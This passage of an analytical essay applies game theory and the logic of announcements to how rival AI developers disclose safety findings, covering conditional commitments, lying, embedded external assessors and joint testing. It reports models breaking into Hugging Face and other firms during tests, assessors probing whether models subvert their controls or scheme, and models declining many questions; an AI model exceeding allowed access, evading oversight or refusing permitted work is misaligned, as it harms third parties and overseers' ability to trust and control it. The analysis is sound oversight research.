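Their formula gives an idea of how short the delay must be. If we use their illustrative figures for profits, discounting and safety progress, and assume that the risk is constant once capability is ahead of safety, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time when the rate of disasters is 0.9 per unit, but only 0.09 units when the rate is 0.6. Reducing the risk by a third shortens the longest tolerable delay by about 85%. The units have no fixed length in months, so only the comparison is informative. Developers that consider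 the danger moderate would have to tell one another about their internal models much sooner than developers that consider it severe.

### Promising to disclose if the other does

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trouble comes from the two outcomes in which one developer speaks alone. A conditional promise can remove them.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about bargainers who commit themselves to a conditional choice. If A promises unconditionally to disclose, B still does better by staying silent. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no commitment by one player alone leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed commitments that depend on the other players' commitments.

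A developer's commitment might read, "I will disclose my results if the other company has also signed this." If both sign, each gets v − c. If only one signs, neither has to disclose, and both get zero. So if v is greater than c, neither can lose by signing, and both gain if both sign. The size of g no longer matters, because neither can read the other's results while withholding its own. But if v is less than c, each would lose from the exchange, so neither has a reason to sign.

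If A promises to disclose if B does, and B promises to disclose if A does, both can keep their promises by disclosing nothing, so the condition in the example refers to signing rather than disclosing. Promises can also be incompatible. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do the opposite of what A does, they cannot both keep their promises. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* considers ways of resolving such conflicts.

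In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended conditional commitments to agents with private information, so that an agent can commit to revealing what it knows if others do the same. Their work builds on Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of having each player submit a computer program that examines the other players' programs before choosing an action. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Companies would have to use contracts instead, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to.

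Whether a company would sign also depends on whether it has already run its tests. Suppose each company gains 4 from the exchange, loses 6 if it publishes a dangerous finding, and loses nothing if it publishes a clean result. A company that knows it has a dangerous finding would lose 2 overall by taking part, so it would refuse. Before the tests, a company that thinks it has a 50% chance of a dangerous finding expects to gain 1 on average. Both companies would therefore sign before testing, but A would refuse to sign afterwards at world 10.

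In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that companies find it easy to make conditional promises to pause development. He argues that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing, which companies tend not to do. He instead defends having one company pause on its own terms and resume if the others do not follow. The equivalent for disclosure would be for A to publish one finding and wait to see whether B responds. If B stays silent, A has lost c once and can stop. It is easier for A to tell whether B has published a report than whether B has paused its research, but A may still be unable to tell whether the report is complete.

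Companies can rely less on promises if an intermediary, like the one described earlier as a protection against lost messages, holds both reports in escrow. This also protects A against a rival that reads A's report and then withholds its own. Since the intermediary publishes both reports or neither, either both companies receive v − c or both receive zero. B could still deposit an empty or misleading report, so the intermediary would need to examine both before releasing either, though this leaves open how far it could trust what it read.

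Cryptography can do part of this job. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a "commit-then-prove" scheme, in which someone irrevocably commits to secret information and can later prove statements about it. If A and B each committed to their test results as soon as testing ended, neither could change its results after seeing the other's. But B could refuse to reveal its results once A had revealed its own, so the companies would still need an intermediary, or a penalty for refusing, to ensure that both reports came out.

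### Do developers face a prisoner's dilemma?

In 2026 people in and around the industry argued over whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to slow AI development. For disclosure, as for slowing down, the answer depends on how the payoffs compare.

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Its signatories argued that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", which Axios called "the classic prisoner's dilemma". By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had expressed support. That month,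 Connor Martin argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a formal version of the pessimistic view. Under the conditions it sets out, the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would be better off with coordinated restraint. No global authority can enforce an agreement, and companies or states can train models covertly. Fear makes restraint harder if the actors see falling behind as a certain and immediate catastrophe but an AI disaster as only possible and further off. The paper accepts, however, that the results of formal race models depend on the numbers put into them.

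Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what exactly prevents a handful of powerful people, several of whom say that AI poses a huge risk, from agreeing to pause. She thought they would probably manage to win the cooperation of others and work out how to verify an agreement. She did not estimate what each company would gain by breaking an agreement, which in a prisoner's dilemma is the obstacle, however capable the people involved.

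*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual argument for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, arguing that the benefits of racing are smaller and the risks greater than the argument assumes. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This matters because the standard argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma treats the other player's choice as fixed. Martin and Kelly (2026) reach a similar conclusion about governments in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

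*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which players choose each round between safe and unsafe development. In a single round, an unsafe player gets 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets 1 and 0.6 respectively. Each player therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the opponent does. But two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma comes from the risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so both would do better playing safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

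Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a coordination game. At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not. With the earlier illustrative figures and a constant risk, the ranges meet at disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

If two firms start level with each other and with safety research, their choice between racing and pacing is not a prisoner's dilemma in any of these ranges. At low risk, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Racing may leave the public worse off, but the model counts only the firms' own losses from a disaster. Once both firms earn more by pacing together, joint pacing is also an equilibrium, because each firm would see the other speed up and could respond.

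If the firms see each other's progress too late, they face a prisoner's dilemma at intermediate risk, and pacing breaks down even though both would prefer it. This explains part of the disagreement, since Grace's optimism is reasonable if rivals would quickly notice a broken agreement, and the pessimism of *The Tragedy of Productivity* is reasonable if they would not. Prompt disclosure of internal capabilities could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A safety finding might also change the game by showing developers that the risk is higher than they thought. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this, because the firms in their model know the risk from the start.

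Disclosure need not be a prisoner's dilemma, even if slowing down is one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. A developer that publishes a finding can keep training its models, so it usually gives up less than one that pauses. But if a regulator responds to A's report by ordering only A to pause, the loss from disclosure, c, includes everything A loses by falling behind B. Most of that loss disappears if the regulator would make both companies pause.

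## Claims that listeners cannot check

In the games above, a developer could keep quiet but could not lie. A real developer can announce that its tests found nothing when they found a dangerous behaviour, and outsiders usually cannot check.

Suppose A announces at world 10 that its tests were clean. If everyone hears this at once, it becomes common knowledge that A said it. Listeners can also rule out the worlds in which a speaker would not have made the statement. If A would say "clean" only when it is true, they can delete the worlds where p is true, but if A would say it whatever its tests found, they can't delete any.

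The same applies to a true confession. If A announces p, it becomes common knowledge that A said p. But p itself becomes common knowledge only if it is common knowledge that A would not say p if it were false. Public announcement logic assumes this, since its speakers say only what they know.

### When listeners believe a lie

If C wrongly trusts A, the logic fails because C would delete the actual world. Believed announcement logic, which *True Lies* (2016) traces to work by Gerbrandy and Groeneveld in 1997, avoids this by keeping every world in the model. Listeners accept an announcement whether or not it is true, and it changes only which worlds each listener considers possible. After A's lie, C no longer considers 11 or 10 possible and so falsely believes that A's tests were clean.

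This rule leaves out the speaker. If it applied to A too, A would consider no world possible, because A knows that its tests were not clean. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) therefore sets out logics that include both a speaker and a listener, and separates lying from bluffing. A speaker lies by saying something it believes to be false, and bluffs by saying something on which it has no opinion. At 10, A would be lying if it said that its own tests were clean, and bluffing if it said that B's were, even though B's were clean. These logics cannot distinguish a lie from an event that speaker and listener observe differently, such as a clerical error in A's report that A has noticed and B has not.

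A lie can even become true when someone tells it. For example, the sentence "A's tests were clean, or C believes that they were" is false at 10, because the tests found a dangerous behaviour and C has no opinion. But if C accepts the sentence, C comes to believe that the tests were clean, which makes the sentence true. This is the reverse of a Moore sentence, which is true but becomes false when someone announces it.

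The harder problem is what C should do when it learns that A lied. In *Dynamics of Lying* (2014), van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of listener. A credulous listener believes everything it hears, even if this makes its beliefs inconsistent. If C is credulous and the auditor later announces p, C has no possible worlds left. A sceptical listener accepts only what fits its existing beliefs, so a sceptical C would accept A's lie and then reject the auditor's correction. A revising listener gives up old beliefs to make room for new ones.

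To model revision, logicians such as Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets rank the worlds by how likely they seem to each agent. An agent believes whatever is true in the likeliest worlds that it cannot rule out. Under one common rule, a listener who trusts a statement moves all the worlds where it is true above all the worlds where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. Proof still deletes worlds. Suppose that A and then B tell C that their tests were clean, after which the auditor proves that at least one developer found a dangerous behaviour:

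| Event | C's ranking, likeliest first | What C believes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | all four level | nothing about p or q |
| A says its tests were clean | 01 and 00, then 11 and 10 | p is false |
| B says its tests were clean | 00, 10, 01, 11 | p and q are both false |
| The auditor proves "at least one of them" | 10, 01, 11 | p is true and q is false |

C reaches the right answer only by luck. If B had spoken before A, C would have ranked 01 above 10 and blamed B. This rule gives priority to the latest speaker, whereas the order of truthful announcements of plain facts makes no difference. The ranking also does not record who has lied before. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* points to models that store the history of communication, in which agents can adapt to the number of past lies they have detected or suspect.

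What groups can achieve also changes. A and B can now make others believe things that go beyond their distributed knowledge. For example, they could convince a trusting C that their models are safe to run together, although nobody has tested this. But distributed knowledge is no longer enough to make others know something. Even when A knows p, A's word cannot give C knowledge of p if A might have said the same thing falsely.

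A also can no longer force positive goals, because B can now contradict A's announcement of p, and what C believes depends on whom C trusts more. A can still force common knowledge that it made the announcement.

### When silence gives the answer away

Listeners learn less from an announcement when the speaker might be lying, but evidence can restore some of what is lost. A verifiable disclosure is a statement backed by evidence that listeners can check, so a false one would be exposed. The speaker can still withhold the evidence, but Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that under some conditions withholding it does not help the speaker.

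Suppose A's tests give its model one of three equally likely grades, "none", "minor" or "serious". C rates the model 2, 1 or 0 according to its grade, and A wants the highest rating it can get. If A stayed silent whatever the grade, C would give the model the average rating of 1. A would then do better to prove a grade of "none", which earns a 2. C would therefore take silence to mean "minor" or "serious" and rate the model 0.5. A would then also do better to prove a grade of "minor", which earns a 1. As a result, A stays silent only when the grade is "serious", and C knows this. Economists call this unravelling.

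In the four-world square, A would publish its evidence whenever its tests were clean, so C can infer from A's silence at world 10 that p is true. A can no longer keep p from C by saying nothing, as it could in the announcement logics.

Costs weaken the argument. Let x be the safety quality of A's model, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A can prove x at a cost of c, and wants C's estimate of x to be high. Robert Verrecchia analysed this kind of problem in 1983. In this simple version, developers below some threshold t stay silent, and C estimates their quality at the average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gains as much from disclosing as from silence, so

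t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If c is 0.1, the lowest 20% of developers stay silent. A developer of quality 0.19 accepts an estimate of 0.1, because proving its true quality would leave it with 0.09. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a different reason for silence, which is that the speaker may have no evidence. Suppose disclosure is free, but there is a chance u that A never ran its tests, and A cannot prove that it has no results. The silent developers are now a mixture. Some have no results, so their average quality is 1/2. Others have results below t, and their average is t/2. C's estimate for a silent developer is the average of the whole mixture, and a developer at the threshold must be content with that estimate:

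t = (u × 1/2 + (1 − u) × t × t/2) / (u + (1 − u) × t)

The solution is t = √u / (1 + √u).

| Chance that A has no results | Results that A would withhold |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1% | the lowest 9% |
| 25% | the lowest 33% |
| 50% | the lowest 41% |

If there is even a 1% chance that A ran no tests, A can hide the worst 9% of possible results. If the chance is 25%, half of the silent developers are withholding results. The remedy is to make public that A ran the tests, even before anyone sees the results. This is another reason for an agreement between developers to name the tests it covers.

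Unravelling also requires that A want every listener to draw the same conclusion. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a developer that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability once it has verifiable evidence. The warning lets defenders prepare, but it may also show a rival that the developer's research is well advanced, and the rival may then make its next investment sooner. If the evidence predicts a strong enough competitive threat, the rival sometimes does this even though the warning has confirmed the hazard. This response hurts advanced developers most, so they withhold warnings more often.

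Paying developers to report produces more warnings but does not solve Ding's problem, because each warning becomes more likely to make the rival speed up. The rival's estimate of the sender's progress stays the same, because a rival that only sometimes speeds up must be indifferent between speeding up and not, and only one estimate makes it indifferent. An observer who saw no change in the technical content of published warnings could therefore miss a change in how rivals respond to them. Ding finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up.

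### Claims that cost nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without penalty and that listeners cannot check. If A always wants C to think its tests were clean, A will make that claim in all four worlds, and C will learn nothing from it.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey something if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Suppose the danger from A's model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. C is now a regulator who wants the strength of its precautions to match the danger. A knows the danger and wants the precautions to be 0.1 below it. If C believed exact figures, A would understate the danger. C would expect this and correct for it, and A would then understate it by more.

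However, A can credibly tell C whether the danger is above or below 0.7. C responds to "below" with precautions of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.7, A wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. When the danger is lower, A prefers the weaker response, and when it is higher, the stronger one, so A has no reason to lie. If A and C disagreed by 0.05, A could credibly distinguish three levels of danger, but if they disagreed by 0.25 or more, A could not credibly tell C anything about the danger.

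Developers' safety claims tend to be vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes them as "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. Crawford and Sobel's theory offers one explanation, but Cotra gives a simpler one: there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Without them, even a developer with no wish to mislead could not make a precise claim.

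### Warnings that look like tactics

A developer that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how this affects two competing developers. Each has a private early warning system that gives it evidence of risk. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

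The developers can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each developer acts only when the risk passes a threshold, and sets that threshold too high for fear of losing its position in the race. For example, both might be willing to stop at a 20% risk of disaster if they could stop together, but otherwise continue until the risk reached 60%. If evidence convinced them that the risk was 40%, neither would stop, and more credible evidence would not help because both already believe the warning.

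The other main result concerns selective disclosure, where the problem is credibility. A developer that picks its evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares. An example that is not from the paper shows why. Suppose B thinks it 50% likely that A's model is dangerous. A's tests are independent, and each raises an alarm 50% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. An alarm from a single test that A named beforehand should raise B's estimate to 83%. But if A ran ten tests and would have shown B one alarm from any of them, B's estimate should rise only to 61%, because ten tests of a harmless model raise at least one alarm 65% of the time. If B does not know how many tests A ran, it cannot tell which figure to use.

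In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in models more capable than B's, B can't reproduce it, so A's warning is least convincing when A is furthest ahead. In Ding's model, a developer with a large lead is also less likely to give the warning. The early-warning paper also assesses how easily developers could manipulate current warning systems. It proposes a simplified way of scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

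### Two developers saying the same thing

In the logic of truthful announcements, a second speaker who repeats the first adds nothing. When speakers may lie, a second voice can help. Suppose C thinks it 50% likely that a certain model is safe. A developer that has examined it always says "safe" if it is, and says so half the time if it is not. After one such report, the chance that the model is safe is

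0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%.

If two developers examine the same model and report independently, an unsafe model gets two favourable reports only a quarter of the time.

| Who says that the model is safe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|
| One developer | 67% |
| Two developers, independently | 80% |
| Two developers that may have colluded (a 50% chance) | 73% |
| Two developers that certainly colluded | 67% |

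The second report is useful only because its author could have disagreed with the first. Two developers that agree beforehand on what to report will give matching reports whether or not the model is safe, so C should treat them as a single source.

A joint statement in which each developer vouches only for its own model does not corroborate either developer's claim. If developers A and B both say that their own tests were clean, and the two results are unrelated, listener C should be 67% sure of each claim but only 44% sure that both are true. To corroborate A's claim, B would have to test A's model.

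A rival's assurance that a model is safe may be more convincing than a friend's. Suppose B would gain by exposing a danger in A's model, and so calls a dangerous model safe only 10% of the time. If B never calls a safe model dangerous, B's assurance alone raises C's estimate that the model is safe to 91%, and assurances from both A and B raise it to 95%. B's warnings are less credible if B might issue false ones to damage A.

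If A and B negotiate the wording of a single agreed text, readers can't see whether the two developers reached their conclusions independently. This complicates the earlier case for publishing such a text. A and B could avoid the problem by writing their findings separately and then publishing them together without changes.

### Fixing a text before anyone reads it

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to help show that it did not change its report before publishing it. The developer first computes a short fingerprint of the report, called a hash, and publishes only the fingerprint. Changing a single character would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a different report with the same fingerprint. When the developer later publishes the report, anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one published earlier.

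The report should include a long random number. Without it, a reader who suspected that A had used one of two standard texts, "found" or "not found", could compute the fingerprint of each and see which matched.

A fingerprint only makes it common knowledge that A had fixed some text by a certain date, so it deletes none of the four worlds. Exchanging fingerprints in advance would stop A and B from later adjusting their reports to match, but they could still have agreed on a story before the exchange.

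Commitments also help against selective disclosure. If A commits to a list of ten tests before running them and later reveals the list, B knows that an alarm came from one of ten tests. But A could secretly run other tests, or commit to several lists and reveal only the most convenient one. An agreement would therefore have to allow only one registered commitment per round of tests.

None of this shows that a report is true. A can commit to a false report, and the fingerprints will still match. Even if A used the commit-then-prove scheme mentioned earlier to show that a secret file contained no recorded alarms, someone would have to confirm that the file came from tests of A's actual model.

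### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers began to let outsiders do this kind of checking on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Instead, the evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*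 (EconoTimes, 2026).

An assessor of this kind plays the part of the auditor in the four-world example. Readers then have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. As with a second developer, how much the assessor's agreement supports the claim depends on whether the assessor would have disagreed if the claim were false.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's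 own early warning threshold.

Readers can check much less of the reasoning behind such verdicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". This resembles the concern in Ding's model that evidence of danger also helps or provokes a rival. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

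In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its results, which can be set beside those of METR and Transluce:

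| Assessor | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the assessor can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
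| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models used only internally | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Dye's argument explains why the right to tell readers about a redaction matters. If an assessor had to hide the fact that evidence was missing, readers could not tell a redaction from a question that nobody had investigated, so the developer could hide bad results by redacting them. Apollo's terms go further for what employees say in conversation. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce will likewise report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of a refusal in either case, which gives OpenAI more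 reason to agree.

A blanket rule bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models, whether the results are good or bad, so the public can learn nothing from its silence about them. But the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may therefore learn of a danger that neither rival developers nor the public can infer.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also checked the redactions. It read the unredacted text and judged the redactions by criteria that included their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers who cannot see the redacted text can at least learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were reasonable.

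An assessor can only report on what it has seen. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot does not provide this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

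The developer also has some say in choosing the assessors. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, though it can screen them only for issues such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

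Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means and tell a careful evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

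Cotra also expects published evidence to create common knowledge between companies. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each makes public. She says these publications seldom contain enough practical detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works. Publishing such detail would help a developer's competitors, and in November Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence was to avoid speeding them up.

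## How AI developers disclose safety information together

Embedded assessors report on one company at a time. Developers also disclose safety information jointly, or at least in response to one another. They exchange findings in private, test each other's models and admit to similar accidents within weeks of each other. Three of them are planning a common body to write rules for such reports. The comparisons below with the logic of announcements are new. The logic assumes that speakers tell the truth, speak voluntarily and lose nothing by speaking, and that everyone hears them at once.

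### A channel for members only

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing scheme has six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
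- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

Developer A's finding, p, could be a weakness or a capability of concern.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the exchanges to prepare guidance and test data on requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and it planned to try sharing with non-member companies. In May it published an issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which calls the first year's results promising and credits the scheme with concrete improvements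 at member companies. Neither document gives a figure or names a flaw that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of these improvements.

The closest match in the logic is the private conversation in which outsiders see that the members are talking but hear nothing. In that conversation the members share everything they know, but under the agreement each company decides what to share, and outsiders cannot see the individual exchanges. If A finds p, C knows that A has a channel for telling B, but not whether A has used it.

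Under the agreement, recipients can also know something without being free to say it. They can use shared information for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving tests, strengthening safeguards or writing internal policies, but warning the public is not one of them. In the logic, B can announce p as soon as B knows it, so ⟨b⟩C_N p would be true. In practice, B could apparently make that announcement only by breaking the agreement. This restriction suits A because, like the contractor's confidentiality agreement in the earlier example, it brings B into the coalition that guards A's secret.

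Members can check some of what they hear. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model. A report about what a rival's unreleased model can do is much harder to check. However, a company that lied would risk its standing with five others it deals with repeatedly.

In the issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It therefore wants information sharing to be separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority of a specific event that meets a set definition. If telling a rival about a near miss also obliged A to tell the regulator, A might tell neither. This argument is plausible, but the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to report. A drawback of the separation is that all six companies could know of a danger that the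 regulator has never heard of. As with any closed channel, they could not then rely on the regulator to act on it.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that one aim was to show how competing developers can work together on safety. The two companies published their results at the same time in August, in separate reports that share the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

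Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

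In the four-world square, A learns q only if someone tells it. But once A has tested B's model, A knows q from its own work and could publish it without B's agreement. Unlike an announcement, testing can also add to what the two developers know between them, if it finds something that B's own tests missed.

The exercise also provided corroboration, which a joint statement usually lacks. Anthropic's favourable assessment of o3 has some credibility because Anthropic, like the rival in the earlier example, stood to gain from finding fault. The same incentive might lead readers to suspect that Anthropic exaggerated its criticism of GPT-4o, but they could partly check this themselves because GPT-4o was on the market.

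Mutual testing could also make rivals lenient, since a developer that writes a harsh report has reason to expect one in return. Both reports contained unflattering results, so any leniency had limits.

A bigger weakness, Felstead points out, is that the companies tested only models they had already released. The tests would not have revealed a danger in a model that A was still using internally, and such models matter most for pacing.

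This is the real arrangement closest to a group announcement. Both developers took part voluntarily, and their reports were public and came out at the same time. By taking part, each company risked bad publicity from its competitor's findings.

### A run of admissions

In the summer of 2026 several developers admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's admission appears to have been the first, since The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which covers an employees' petition from July, already quotes it. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, concluded that the AI company Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in.

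Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company's models had been told the tests were simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

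The dates are consistent with each disclosure having prompted the next, but they do not prove it. The companies were running similar tests in the same months, so they could have found similar accidents independently. Showing that the disclosures were linked would require knowing when each developer discovered its incident and whether it had already decided to publish when its rivals published.

One admission may encourage another, because it can make a rival's silence look more suspicious. Suppose C thinks there is a 30% chance that B has had such an incident, and a 50% chance that B would admit it if so. If B says nothing, C should think it 18% likely that B is hiding an incident. Now suppose A's admission persuades C that these incidents are common, raising C's initial estimate to 60%. If B says nothing, C should then think it 43% likely that B is hiding one. B now has less to lose by admitting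 an incident, because C already suspects it more strongly.

The victim of a break-in may also find out about it, in which case A can no longer guarantee C's ignorance. Hugging Face, for example, might be able to identify OpenAI from its own records. So a developer that appears to confess freely may simply expect someone else to reveal the incident if it does not.

A developer's admission that its model broke into other companies' systems is easier to believe than most safety claims, because the developer has little reason to invent a break-in and those companies can contradict a false account. But the companies cannot reveal an incident they never noticed, and readers cannot tell whether a developer's list is complete.

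The admissions also exposed the companies to criticism. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites incidents of this kind as evidence that leading AI companies were failing to police themselves or to design safe experiments. The announcements were public and probably true, but they were not simultaneous or without drawbacks for the companies, and it is unclear how far they were voluntary.

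### Employees speaking for themselves

In "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that The Decoder covered, more than 1,200 employees called for international coordination. They wanted tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that the companies and governments involved could slow it down if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but all of them signed as individuals, and no company made a commitment.

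If the signatures were truthful announcements of the same fact, one would have been as informative as 1,200. The extra names matter because they show everyone, including the signatories, how many insiders are willing to say this publicly. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought the statement's main value was in building a shared awareness that coordination was necessary. In the coordination game described earlier, evidence about the attitudes of a rival's senior staff could lead a developer to disclose.

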